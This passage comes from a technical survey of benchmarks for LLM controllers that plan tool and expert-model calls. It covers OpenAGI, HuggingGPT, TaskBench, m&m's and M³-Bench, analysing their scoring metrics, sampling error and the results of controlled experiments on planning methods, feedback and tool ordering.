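| Claude 2, few-shot | 0.4332 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.3772 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, trained with RLTF | 0.3735 | 0.28 |

LLaMA-2-13B's three averages add up to 1.12, almost the same as GPT-3.5's 1.13. But text contributes only about 0.25 to LLaMA's total, compared with 0.38 for GPT-3.5. The rest comes from the two metrics that score images, which cover only 17 of the 185 tasks.

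These figures are a sensitivity check, not a replacement for the published scores. Ge and colleagues tested on a small part of the benchmark and don't report its composition, so the right weights for their experiment are unknown. For instance, a test set with equal numbers from each of the six input and output categories would give about 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.3 for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 scores higher under either set of weights. If the parser did delete Fill Mask from GPT-3.5's plans, the model's real lead was even larger.

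A plain mean keeps one kind of output from dominating the score of a benchmark that claims to cover several. If the averages were weighted by task count, text would make up 91% of the score. But the plain mean can give two tasks the weight of a whole kind of output, and two are too few to represent it. Reporting the three averages separately, as Ge and colleagues also do, avoids choosing between the two weightings. Li and colleagues treat the three metric groups as separate tasks and add a fourth group of problems that need a tree-structured plan. They score each of these problems with the metric for its type of output.

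### About 18 test tasks

Ge and colleagues tested the controllers on 10% of the tasks, which is about 18. With so few, luck in the choice of tasks matters a great deal. If a controller succeeds on a share *p* of all tasks and the test uses *n* of them at random, the standard error of its measured success rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 18, the standard error is √(0.25 / 18) ≈ 0.12, or 12 percentage points. A controller that can solve half the tasks would often score between 38% and 62%, and the usual 95% range is about twice as wide. The 100 samples for each task don't narrow this range, because they all share one plan.

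OpenAGI scores outputs by similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such scores vary less than pass-or-fail results with the same average, so 12 points is an upper estimate for an ordinary mean over 18 tasks. But the published overall score is not an ordinary mean. A third of it depends on one or two text-to-image tasks and another third on perhaps two or three photo restorations, so it could easily be less stable than the formula suggests.

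Comparisons between controllers are a little safer, since all of them were given the same tasks and an easy selection would raise all their scores. But the 6-point difference between Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 still means very little. GPT-4's 15-point lead over GPT-3.5 is more believable, partly because GPT-4 also has by far the best BERTScore, which covers the most tasks. The benefit of examples is the firmest result, at 23 to 29 points across all three commercial models. The difference of 0.0037 between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-13B is far too small to support any ranking.

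A larger test would have been easy to run. The printed prompt uses two tasks as few-shot examples, so a controller with no other training could be tested on the remaining 183. With *p* = 0.5, the standard error would fall to less than 4 percentage points. Because the tasks are so similar, that figure would still overstate the precision for new kinds of request, but the larger test would at least settle how the models compare on OpenAGI's own tasks.

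### Good plans and weak experts

Despite these problems, scoring the output has the great advantage of accepting any plan that works. A photo with four kinds of damage allows 24 orders of repair, and a benchmark that stores only one as correct would reject the other 23. OpenAGI runs whatever plan the controller proposes, so an unexpected order that gives a cleaner photo can score higher than the human-written solution. The score can also separate two plans that use the same experts in different orders, if the metric is sensitive to the difference.

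The disadvantage of scoring the final output is that either a bad plan or a weak expert model can cause a low score. Ma and colleagues checked the results of correct plans for *m&m's* and found that weak experts are common enough to matter.

Scoring the final output can also reward a flawed plan. An image classifier may recognise a dog in a slightly blurry photo without help, in which case a plan that skips the deblurrer gets full marks. That score is right for a user who only wants the label, since the extra step would have wasted time, but it hides a mistake from a researcher who wants to know whether the controller understood the request.

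Two further measurements would make the scores easier to interpret. Ge and colleagues already have a human-written solution for each task, and running it through the same experts would show roughly how much a good plan can achieve with those tools. Running each task without any repairs would show how much a controller gets for free. With a score *S*, a floor *F* from the unrepaired input and a ceiling *C* from the human plan, the controller's own contribution would be about

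(*S* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*).

GPT-4's published BERTScore of 0.63 can't be used to judge how well it planned compared with a person without the average score for the human plans. If they averaged 0.65, for example, then GPT-4 planned almost as well as a person in 2023, and the experts caused most of the remaining errors. If they averaged 0.95, GPT-4's plans were much worse than a person's.

Output scoring also affects which agents can be tested. *AIOS Compiler* left out ReAct, which works step by step as Visual ChatGPT does, because ReAct needs results in text and some of OpenAGI's are images. The scores in *AIOS Compiler* and OpenAGI therefore describe controllers that plan everything in advance. A weak expert probably lowers their scores more than it would lower those of an agent that can check its own work.

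## Comparing the model's plan with a reference plan

A weak expert model can ruin the output of a good plan, so researchers who want to measure the controller alone often ignore the output and count how much of the reference plan the controller reproduces. This takes little compute because no expert model has to run. The main difficulty is scoring a plan that differs from the reference but would have worked.

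### HuggingGPT's planning test

In *HuggingGPT*, Shen and colleagues collected 3,497 requests from annotators and had GPT-4 write the reference plans. Of these, 1,450 needed one task, 1,917 a sequence of tasks and 130 a branching plan. Other models then planned the same requests. The comparison checked only the types of task, not their arguments, so a plan that sent the wrong photo to the right kind of model counted as correct. For single-task requests, GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4's choice of task 53% of the time, and Vicuna-7B, a small open model, matched it 24% of the time.

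GPT-4's plans are a doubtful standard, though. Shen and colleagues had experts write reference plans for 46 complex requests, and GPT-4 reached an accuracy of only 41% for sequences and 58% for branching plans. There were fewer than 25 requests of each kind, so one request changes the figure by four points or more. Even so, GPT-4's plans differed from the experts' often enough to cast doubt on the plans it wrote for the larger set. A controller that planned better than GPT-4 would lose points on that set whenever it avoided one of GPT-4's mistakes.

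Branching requests often have more than one good plan, so Shen and colleagues also used GPT-4 to judge whether each plan for these requests was accurate. Half of GPT-3.5's plans were judged accurate. This method can give credit to a plan that nobody anticipated, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

### How TaskBench writes its requests

In TaskBench, Shen and colleagues reversed the procedure by starting with a plan and then producing a request to fit it. The plans come from three tool graphs. The first has the 23 Hugging Face tools and 225 arrows. The second has 40 multimedia tools, such as a video downloader and a program that joins audio files, and 449 arrows. The third has 40 everyday services, such as shopping and web search, and 1,560 arrows. Every service there has an arrow to each of the other 39, because an arrow means only that someone might use one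 service after another.

A program samples a piece of one graph. The piece has up to ten tools and can be a single tool, a chain or a branching graph. GPT-4 then writes a request that would need exactly those tools, along with the steps and arguments. Shen and colleagues call this "back-instruct". In the same answer, GPT-4 must also check its own work in the role of a strict teacher.

Two automatic checks then filter the requests. One compares the tools and arrows in GPT-4's answer with those in the sampled piece, and the other uses the teacher model's verdict. People review the remaining requests and revise or discard some of them. Of 12,217 requests for the Hugging Face tools, 8,456 passed both automatic checks and 7,546 also passed human review. The three sets together have about 17,000 requests.

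The arrows improve the requests. Three experts rated 50 samples from 1 to 5, and requests written with the arrows averaged 3.89 for naturalness. The average fell to 3.44 when GPT-4 was given the sampled tools without the arrows, and to 2.18 when GPT-4 chose the tools itself.

Some references are still wrong. In a separate check of 148 samples, Shen and colleagues found errors in 18, or 12%. In one, the user wants to find articles about climate change, analyse their sentiment and translate the non-English ones. The reference plan searches, analyses the sentiment and then translates, so the translator receives a sentiment label instead of an article. A controller that translated the articles before analysing them would match all the tools in the reference but none of the arrows.

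### Scores for tools, arrows and arguments

TaskBench represents a plan as a small graph in which nodes are tools and arrows are the connections between them. It scores several parts of the plan separately.

Node F1 compares the two sets of tools. Precision is the share of the controller's tools that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's tools that the controller chose. F1 combines them with the same formula as BERTScore. Edge F1 does the same for the arrows, counting an arrow only if the tools at both ends are right.

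For chains, TaskBench also reports the normalised edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the controller's chain into the reference, scaled by length. Lower is better. Two more F1 scores cover tool invocation. One counts pairs of a tool and an argument name, and the other counts triples that add the argument's value. TaskBench also measures how many words the controller's description of the steps shares with the reference description.

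Suppose the reference plan for the German caption is to denoise, colourise, caption and translate, and the controller colourises before it denoises. Both plans use the same tools, so node F1 is 1. The reference plan's three arrows are denoise to colourise, colourise to caption, and caption to translate. The controller's are colourise to denoise, denoise to caption, and caption to translate. Only the last arrow matches, so edge precision, recall and F1 are all 1/3.

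The table compares this plan with two others. The edit distance here is the number of changes divided by four, the length of the longer chain.

| Controller's plan | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise, colourise, caption, translate (same as reference) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Colourise, denoise, caption, translate | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Colourise, caption, translate | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
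| Denoise, colourise, classify, translate | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The user might be satisfied with the second plan, which makes all the repairs and returns a German caption. The third plan never removes the noise, yet it scores better than the second on edge F1 and edit distance. The fourth returns a German class label instead of the requested caption, yet its edge F1 is no lower than the second's. Only node F1 ranks the second plan above both faulty ones, but it ignores order, so it would also give a perfect score to a plan that cannot run because it translates before captioning.

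The argument scores have a similar problem. In TaskBench's format, a tag such as "node 1" stands for the output of the step with that number, counting from 0. The captioner takes the output of node 1 in both the reference and the swapped plan, although node 1 is the colouriser in one plan and the denoiser in the other. Comparing the tags literally therefore accepts two of the swapped plan's four values, those for the captioner and the translator. If the program instead checked which tool had produced each input, only the translator's value would match.

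### TaskBench's results from 2023

TaskBench's published scores are now of historical interest. These are the overall results for four commercial models of the time:

| Controller | Hugging Face: node F1 | Edge F1 | Multimedia: node F1 | Edge F1 | Everyday services: node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.54 | 54.70 | 90.90 | 69.27 | 96.91 | 80.53 |
| Claude 2 | 79.00 | 43.51 | 80.94 | 53.01 | 93.52 | 75.31 |
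| Gemini Pro | 76.62 | 43.50 | 81.54 | 52.07 | 90.75 | 59.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.49 | 33.36 | 72.83 | 44.02 | 85.37 | 60.67 |

GPT-4 had the best node and edge scores on all three sets. Every model scored higher on choosing tools (nodes) than on connecting them (edges), by up to 36 points. Some of that gap comes from how the scores are calculated, since one wrong tool in the middle of a chain makes two edges wrong, and a harmless swap in the order of tools can make more wrong.

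The arrows for everyday services are especially suspect. Any service in this graph may follow any other, so the sampled arrows are partly arbitrary, and a request may not contain enough information to recover them. On branching plans for these services, GPT-4's node F1 was 96.41, but its edge F1 was only 42.01. Its edge F1 was 83.47 on chains, where a request can simply list the steps in order.

On the Hugging Face tools, GPT-3.5's node F1 was oddly lower when the reference had one tool (56.91) than when it was a chain (72.63), probably because GPT-3.5 added tools nobody had asked for. If the reference has one tool and the model calls that tool plus another, precision drops to 1/2 and F1 to 0.67.

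Shen and colleagues also counted how often GPT-4 reproduced the whole graph exactly:

| Tools in the reference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches (%) | 96 | 85 | 60 | 54 | 42 | 39 | 25 |

The overall figure is 67%, but it falls to 53% without the third of requests that need only one tool. The decline with length is roughly what we would expect if GPT-4 had the same, independent chance of error at each tool. With an 84% chance of getting each tool and its connections right, it would match 59% of plans with three tools, 42% with five and 25% with eight. Long plans may therefore be difficult mostly because they offer more chances to differ from the reference, including in harmless ways. The total of 6,281 requests equals the number of multimedia requests that had passed the automatic checks but not the human one, so some of GPT-4's "errors" are probably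 faults in the reference.

To check whether TaskBench scores agree with human judgement, Shen and colleagues compared the ranking of language models by score with a ranking made by people. They report an average Kendall coefficient of 0.89 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.78. Both coefficients equal 1 when two rankings are identical.

The reported 0.89 may not be the usual Kendall coefficient, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For two rankings that agree well, that coefficient is usually lower than Spearman's, but here it is higher, and the table's caption describes it as the proportion of aligned pairs. If 0.89 is that proportion, the usual coefficient would be 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78, which is still strong agreement. However, this agreement is only about which models are better overall. A score can rank models correctly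 and still reject many good plans if it rejects them at a similar rate for every model.

### Several plans can be right

The main objection to reference plans is that a request can have several correct plans while the benchmark stores only one. In an example from the HuggingGPT prompt, a user asks what animal is in a picture and what it is doing, and the sample plan uses four tools: a captioner, a classifier, an object detector and a visual question answering model. A controller might answer both parts of the question with the visual question answering model alone. Scored against the sample plan, the controller's plan would have a precision of 1, a recall of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.4.

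Plans score higher when people rate them than when they are compared with a single reference plan. When human experts rated HuggingGPT on 130 requests, they found 78% of GPT-3.5's plans reasonable. On the 46 requests with expert-written references, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 18% for sequential plans and 21% for branching plans. The two sets contain different requests, so the gap doesn't measure how often the comparison wrongly rejects a plan, but it is wide enough to suggest that the references exclude many acceptable plans.

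Ma and colleagues responded to the objection by adding alternative plans to *m&m's*. For each tool, they searched for others with the same input and output types, and asked GPT-4 for tools that do the same job. They checked the candidates by hand, then combined the approved tools at every position in a plan. A plan that classifies an image and then generates text from the label gains three alternatives, because a captioner, an object detector or a visual question answering model can replace the classifier.

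Accepting alternative plans changed between 1% and 5% of examples from wrong to correct for most models. GPT-4's plan accuracy, the share of plans with exactly the right list of tools, rose from 70.6% to 72.4%, and Gemini Pro's rose from 41.8% to 45.6%. Both models are versions from around the start of 2024. On this evidence, other valid plans explain only a small part of the models' errors in *m&m's*.

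That conclusion doesn't apply to longer plans. The method replaces tools but never reorders them, so it would reject a plan that colourised an image before denoising it. Plans in *m&m's* have at most three tools, which leaves little room for reordering, whereas four image repairs can run in 24 orders. People also checked each replacement tool in general, not every resulting plan, so some alternatives may not suit a particular request.

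We can better test a reference plan by checking whether plans that match it also give good results. Ma and colleagues had people judge the final results for 85 requests, chosen because the tools worked reasonably well on them. When the models planned all the steps at once, people accepted 70% of GPT-4's results and 43% of the open model Mixtral-8x7B's. On the full set of 882 requests, the two models had matched the reference list of tools 71% and 46% of the time. The sample is small, and the averages could be similar even if human judgments and reference matches differed on individual requests. Still, for short plans with working tools, comparing a model's plan with a reference doesn't seem far too strict.

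Argument values are harder to compare with a reference because many different values can be correct. For example, many prompts would work for an image generator asked to illustrate a shark for a children's book. GPT-4's plan accuracy fell from 71% to about 15% when Ma and colleagues required every value to match exactly. It rose to just over 40% when they also accepted text values that implied the reference text, so differences in wording explain about half of the drop.

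### Matching calls by similarity in M³-Bench

M³-Bench scores arguments by similarity instead of requiring an exact match. Zhou and colleagues built it from 28 kinds of task and 232 tools on 27 servers. The controller has to interpret an image before it can call most of the tools usefully. In one task, the user uploads a photo of a fish caught in New Jersey. The controller must identify the species, look it up, find a fishing spot, check the weather there, plan a route, and list nearby restaurants and bait shops.

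The 211 reference plans contain 1,337 calls, grouped into steps of calls that don't depend on each other and can run at the same time. To make a reference plan, one language model carries out the task with live tools. A second model removes failed or unnecessary calls and merges steps that could run together, and people check the result. Thirty researchers compared 600 pairs of original and cleaned-up plans and preferred the cleaned-up plan in 589 of them.

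The scoring first has to decide which of the controller's calls corresponds to which reference call. It works as follows:

1. A program writes each call as a line of text containing the tool's name and its arguments, and ignores the order of items where order doesn't matter.
2. A neural network called a sentence encoder turns each line into an embedding. The similarity of two calls is the cosine between their embeddings.
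3. The program sorts the calls by tool. Only calls to the same tool can match, so a weather lookup can't earn credit for a missing map search.
4. Each possible pair receives a cost of 1 minus its similarity. Pairs with a similarity below 0.6 receive a penalty instead.
5. For each tool, the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost.
6. The program discards any remaining pair below 0.6. The rest are the matches.

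The fifth step matters when a plan uses a tool more than once. Suppose the reference makes two product searches and so does the controller, with these similarities:

| | Controller's first search | Controller's second search |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's first search | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Reference's second search | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A simpler method would match the highest-scoring pair first, at 0.95. The remaining pair scores 0.50, below the threshold, so only one search would match. The Hungarian algorithm instead compares the total costs of complete pairings. This pairing costs 0.05 plus the penalty for the pair below the threshold, while the other costs 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. With any penalty above 0.20, the algorithm chooses the other pairing, in which both searches match.

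Zhou and colleagues set the thresholds by asking the same researchers to label 40 pairs of calls as strongly, moderately or weakly related. Cut-offs of 0.6 for a match and 0.8 for a strong match agreed best with the labels. In one low-rated pair, the reference looks up the drug spironolactone and the controller looks up "Urinary system drugs".

Once the calls have partners, recall is the share of reference calls with a match, and precision is the share of the controller's calls with one. Argument similarity is the average similarity of the strong matches. Three more scores cover structure. Step coherence falls when the controller spreads a single reference step over several of its own, and merge purity falls when it crams several reference steps into one. Order consistency is

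1 − (pairs of matched calls in the wrong order) / (pairs of matched calls that can be compared).

Order consistency penalises a swap less than edge F1 does. If all four calls in the German caption plan are matched, there are six pairs to compare, and swapping the denoiser and the colouriser reverses one of them. Order consistency is then 5/6, compared with an edge F1 of 1/3. Matching also ignores the step in which a call occurs, so a controller that makes a bad call and later corrects it still gets credit for the correction.

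### What M³-Bench found

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had the highest average score (0.482) of the 14 models Zhou and colleagues tested. Newer models have since replaced it and the others in the table.

| Controller (2025) | Recall | Precision | Argument similarity | Calls per task | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.627 | 0.264 | 0.583 | 14.8 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.501 | 0.449 | 0.433 | 7.0 | 0.423 |
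| Grok 4 | 0.465 | 0.387 | 0.408 | 7.6 | 0.411 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.354 | 7.0 | 0.333 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.193 | 0.480 | 0.166 | 2.7 | 0.205 |

GPT-5 found more of the reference calls than any other model, but nearly three-quarters of its calls matched no reference call. The references average 6.3 calls per task, and GPT-5 made more than twice as many. Some of the extra calls were probably retries or useful checks, but all of them lower its precision. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the best precision because it attempted so few calls.

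The models failed in different ways. Some open models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, often called tools that did not exist. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, when comparing the air quality at two landmarks, once mistook a building in Tokyo for one in Xining, China, and made a valid map search for the wrong place. A text-only benchmark would not have exposed this error, because the request would have had to name the city.

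Two parts of the average score are less reliable than the rest. The first is order consistency, where GPT-5 scored only 0.290. Zhou and colleagues weight the structural scores by recall, so GPT-5 could not have scored above 0.627 even if every matched call had been in the right order. All 14 models also scored exactly 0 on order in two tasks, pricing items in a photo and planning a visit to an attraction. Most likely, the program records 0 when there is no pair of steps to compare, which would lower every model's average.

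The second weak part is the two scores given by a panel of four language models, one for whether the controller completed the task and one for whether it covered the key steps. GPT-5's completion score is exactly 0.640 on tasks as different as finding a cinema and comparing medicines, so these scores don't seem to measure performance on individual tasks. The six scores that come from matching are more reliable. Their plain mean is 0.453 for GPT-5 and 0.420 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a smaller lead than in the published averages.

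Similarity scoring handles differences in wording but only partly handles tasks with several valid plans. A controller that gets the right answer with a different tool gets no credit for that call. Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing tools that overlap as little as possible, though a real user's tools might overlap more. Similarity scoring can also miss important differences in numbers. Two calls that crop the same photo differ only in their coordinates, so a sentence encoder may represent them almost identically even if one isolates the elephant and the other the horse.

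### Requests written backwards

Starting from a plan, as TaskBench does, guarantees that every request has a reference plan, but it also shapes the requests. One of TaskBench's samples came from a piece of graph that turns audio into an image, joins images, colourises, changes the style and extracts text. From this, GPT-4 wrote a request to make a picture from a piece of music, merge it with a photo, add more colour and extract any text in the result. Each step follows from the one before, but it's hard to imagine anyone needing the whole chain.

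The wording of a request can also reveal the plan. In another sample, the user wants to download an audio file, reduce the background noise, apply a reverb effect and combine it with a second file. The reference tools are Audio Downloader, Audio Noise Reduction, Audio Effects and Audio Splicer. As in OpenAGI, much of the task is matching words. *m&m's* also generates requests from sampled tools, but Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 not to mention the tools and to base each request on a real input.

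Every TaskBench request has a solution, so the benchmark can't test whether a controller detects when its tools are inadequate. GPT-4's instructions also allow each tool only once per plan. That rules out requests like OpenAGI's masked question about a masked document, which needs the word-filling model twice. Because GPT-4 wrote both the requests and the references, its lead in the results may be partly due to the references dividing up tasks the way it does. Human filtering removes bad samples but wouldn't remove that advantage.

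The input files named in TaskBench requests, such as "example.jpg", don't exist, and its everyday services have documentation but no working programs. Ma and colleagues criticise both gaps, because nobody can run an unexpected plan to check whether it works. There are also no images for a controller to use in planning and no error messages to help it correct a plan. Any fact about a photo's contents must be in the request if the plan depends on it. *m&m's* supplies real images, text and recordings along with working tools, and it builds the reference plans with a fixed program instead of GPT-4, which removes one source of wrong references.

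The requests that annotators submitted for HuggingGPT give some idea of how far TaskBench's generated requests are from ordinary use. The annotators' requests have an average length of 13 and their plans average 1.8 tasks, while TaskBench's requests for Hugging Face tools have an average length of 41 and plans that average 3.5 tools. People tend to ask for less at a time and leave more unsaid, so a controller must infer steps that TaskBench's requests usually state.

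## Controlled experiments on planning, feedback and tool order

A controller's score depends on its language model and on design decisions, such as whether the controller plans everything in advance, which error messages it receives and how many tools it can choose from. To measure the effect of one decision, researchers change it and keep the model and the requests the same. Any change in the score larger than chance would explain is then due to that decision.

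### How m&m's selects its requests

Ma and colleagues designed *m&m's* for such comparisons. Its 33 working tools are 13 expert models, 11 image operations such as cropping, and 9 public online services such as weather reports. The input files come from 11 existing datasets. In one request, a user wants to learn about a garment in a photo. The plan is to classify the garment, which is a kimono, and then look up "kimono" on Wikipedia.

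The 1,565 plans that all three annotators approved came from a generated set of 4,427. On average, two annotators agreed on 75.75% of the plans. With three yes-or-no votes, either the verdict is unanimous and all three pairs of annotators agree, or it is split and only one pair does. If *u* is the share of unanimous verdicts, then

*u* + (1 − *u*) / 3 = 0.7575,

which gives *u* ≈ 0.64. The annotators therefore split on about 36% of the plans. Dropping the disputed plans makes the references more trustworthy, but it also leaves the clearest requests, so scores on *m&m's* are probably higher than they would be on the full set.

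Ma and colleagues removed 349 examples with poor results and another 334 because image generation appeared far too often. That left 882 for testing, of which 70 need one tool, 159 need two and 653 need three. Removing the poor results keeps weak tools from obscuring the comparison between planning methods, but it also means the experiments show little about how a controller handles poor output from a tool.

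### Planning all at once or step by step

Ma and colleagues tested ten language models, the newest from spring 2024. Every model chose tools better when it wrote the whole plan at once than when it chose one call at a time. GPT-3.5 improved the most, by 21.8 points in tool F1, which works like TaskBench's node F1.

The main reason was that models stopped too early. After each step, the program told the model that its call had succeeded, and many models took this as a sign that the whole request was complete. In the kimono example, a model might classify the garment, receive a success message and stop without ever searching Wikipedia. The share of plans with exactly the right list of tools fits this explanation:

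| Controller (early 2024) | Planning | 1 tool | 2 tools | 3 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | All at once | 74% | 73% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | Step by step | 67% | 29% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | All at once | 79% | 81% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | Step by step | 84% | 70% | 57% |

Stopping early does no harm when a request needs only one tool, and GPT-4 did slightly better on these requests when it planned step by step than when it planned all at once. It did worse step by step when requests needed two or more tools. These figures come from runs in which the program checked only that it could read the model's answer. When the program also ran each call and reported the result, GPT-4's step-by-step accuracy on three-tool requests fell from 57% to 44%, while its accuracy when planning all at once barely changed. Reports of successful calls apparently made GPT-4 more likely to stop early. A message that repeated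 the original request might narrow the gap between the two methods.

When GPT-4 planned step by step, it also needed 3.5 turns per request instead of one, and about four times as much input text. People judged its final results on 85 requests and accepted 49% when it planned step by step and 70% when it planned all at once.

In 2024, the advantage in exact plan accuracy was 40 points for GPT-3.5 but only 9 for GPT-4. Because the gap shrank so much from one model to the next, it is a poor guide to models released two years later.

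### Error messages and plan formats

The second comparison concerned feedback. In the basic setting, the program reported only when it couldn't read the plan. Verification added a check against fixed rules: whether each tool exists, whether it can accept the previous tool's output, and whether the argument names are right. Execution feedback came from running the plan and returning its output or error message. The controller could then revise its plan. The table shows the effect of adding verification:

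| Controller | Tool F1 before | Change | Pass rate before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 42.27 | −3.45 | 38.10 | +29.93 |
| Llama-2-70B | 54.40 | −0.35 | 31.52 | +39.80 |
| Gemini Pro | 69.38 | +1.18 | 77.32 | +13.27 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 80.52 | −0.65 | 89.46 | +6.69 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 88.46 | −0.60 | 97.73 | +1.13 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 89.28 | −0.22 | 96.37 | +2.61 |

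Feedback often raised the pass rate by 20 to 30 points for the weaker models, and by nearly 40 for Llama-2-70B. It barely improved tool selection and sometimes made it slightly worse. None of the checks tests whether a tool suits the request, so a plan that uses a classifier instead of a captioner can pass them all. Models also tended to change more than they needed to. When asked to correct one argument, they sometimes replaced or deleted a correct tool.

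Verification feedback improved argument names more than execution feedback did, because it showed exactly where the mistake was. Raw error messages could be vague and lead to wrong repairs.

One row of the published table appears to contain a copying error, because it lists the same changes in tool F1 for Mixtral-8x7B as for Gemini Pro, to two decimal places. The figures in the appendix imply that verification lowered Mixtral's tool F1 by 0.85 instead of raising it by 1.18, which fits the general pattern better.

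A higher pass rate doesn't guarantee better answers. People accepted 64% of GPT-4's results when it received all the feedback and 70% when it received only the basic kind, a difference within the margin of error. But an automatic comparison of outputs on 210 requests showed gains for most of the other models, the largest more than 10 points.

GPT-4o had the highest tool F1 of the models tested, and its pass rate was above 96%, which left little room for improvement. The benchmark therefore can't show whether feedback helps stronger models on harder tasks.

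The third comparison was between plans written as Python code and plans in JSON, which lists each tool and its arguments in labelled fields. Nearly all the models chose tools about equally well in both formats, but their JSON plans ran without error much more often. A common mistake in Python was failing to retrieve an earlier tool's output correctly. This was rarer in JSON, which allows fewer ways to write that step. The gap was smaller for two models that specialise in code, which suggests that the gap was due more to how 2024 models were trained than to any lasting advantage of JSON.

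### Changing the list of tools

A controller that reads descriptions of 33 tools has more chances to choose the wrong one than a controller that reads three. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on image requests from GTA, a benchmark with working tools. The requests were of three types: reading numbers in a picture and calculating with them, counting objects and calculating, and looking up a fact on the web. The same agent handled the same 112 test requests, first with all 14 tools and then with a shorter list for each type.

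To shorten a list, Zhang and colleagues first ran the agent on practice requests. They then kept each answer fixed, deleted one tool's output from the record, and measured how much less probable the answer became under the model. For a tool *s*, the score is

*I*(*s*) = *L*(answer | full record) − *L*(answer | record without *s*),

where *L* is the average log-probability of the pieces of text in the answer. The tools with the highest average scores stay on the list. For reading and calculating, these were a text reader and one tool for the arithmetic. The method needs correct answers only to decide how many tools to keep.

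| Controller | All 14 tools | Random short list | Chosen short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.1% | 6.3% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.1% | 5.4% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.7% | 11.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.6% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 24.1% | 14.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2% | 17.0% | 45.5% |

Six of the seven models did better with the chosen list. The exception, Qwen2.5-14B, answered eight requests correctly instead of nine, a negligible difference. Some of the gains were also small, at five or six requests out of 112, but the combined total for the seven models rose from 122 correct answers to 166. Random lists of the same length usually did worse than the full set, so shortening a list helps only if the right tools remain on it. Choosing tools by how well their descriptions matched the requests also did worse than offering all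 14.

The score measures which tools influenced an answer, not whether they made it correct, so a tool that regularly misleads the model could rank high. Zhang and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers often gave similar rankings, which makes this weakness less of a concern on their tasks.

Longer tool lists lower accuracy more. On a text-only benchmark with invented tools, Zhang and colleagues expanded the list from 30 tools to 240 by adding ones that returned plausible but useless numbers. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell to 34.5% with 240 tools but never dropped below 53.8% with 30. OpenAGI has 14 tools, *m&m's* has 33 and M³-Bench has 232, so any differences between scores on these benchmarks may be partly due to list length. The models in this study had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less affected.

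### Why the order of repairs matters

With the right tools chosen, the controller still has to put them in order. Suppose that one kind of damage, *D*₁, happens to a photo before another, *D*₂. If the repair tools were exact inverses, they would have to run in reverse:

original = *D*₁⁻¹(*D*₂⁻¹(damaged photo)).

*Multi-Agent Image Restoration* (2025) bases its planning on the rule that degradations should be removed in the reverse of the order in which they occurred. A lens blurs the scene before the sensor adds noise, so the denoiser runs first.

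Real tools aren't exact inverses. Suppose that blur cuts a component of the image, such as a fine texture, from *x* to 0.1*x*, and the camera then adds noise *n*. A deblurrer has to multiply by ten to restore the texture, and it multiplies the noise as well:

10 × (0.1*x* + *n*) = *x* + 10*n*.

If a denoiser always removed the same fraction of the noise and nothing else, the order still wouldn't matter. But a denoiser has to decide what counts as noise. Take a very simple one that sets every value below 5 to zero and leaves the rest alone, and suppose that the noise adds 1 to three components:

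| True value | After blur and noise | Denoise, then deblur | Deblur, then denoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 110 | 110 |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The strong texture comes out the same whether the photo is denoised or deblurred first. Denoising first erases the faint texture, while deblurring first keeps it but also creates a texture where there was none. The better result depends on the photo.

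Expert models are also limited because each was trained on a particular kind of damage. *Hybrid Agents for Image Restoration* (2025) argues that chains of repairs ignore how different kinds of damage interact and how each tool changes the next tool's input. For example, enlarging a rainy photo also enlarges the streaks, and a rain remover may then fail to recognise them.

Ge and colleagues give one example in which the same four repairs, applied in two different orders, produce unequal results. They give no scores for it, so the example proves that order can matter but not how often or how much.

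### Two orders for each pair of repairs

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Intelligent Agentic System for Complex Image Restoration Problems*, tested order systematically. Their system, AgenticIR, has three to six tools for each of eight kinds of damage. For eight pairs of damage, they took 20 images each and tried the repairs in both orders. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then judged whether each kind of damage was still present. The failure rates below are averages over the two kinds:

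| Damage | Better order | Failure rate | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, low resolution | Remove rain, enlarge | 14% | 32% |
| Defocus blur, JPEG marks | Remove JPEG marks, deblur | 20% | 28% |
| Darkness, noise | Denoise, brighten | 32% | 35% |
| Motion blur, darkness | Deblur, brighten | 23% | 26% |
| Motion blur, low resolution | Deblur, enlarge | 16% | 19% |
| Rain, haze | Remove rain, remove haze | 21% | 24% |
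| Defocus blur, haze | Deblur, remove haze | 18% | 20% |
| Noise, JPEG marks | No difference | 26% | 26% |

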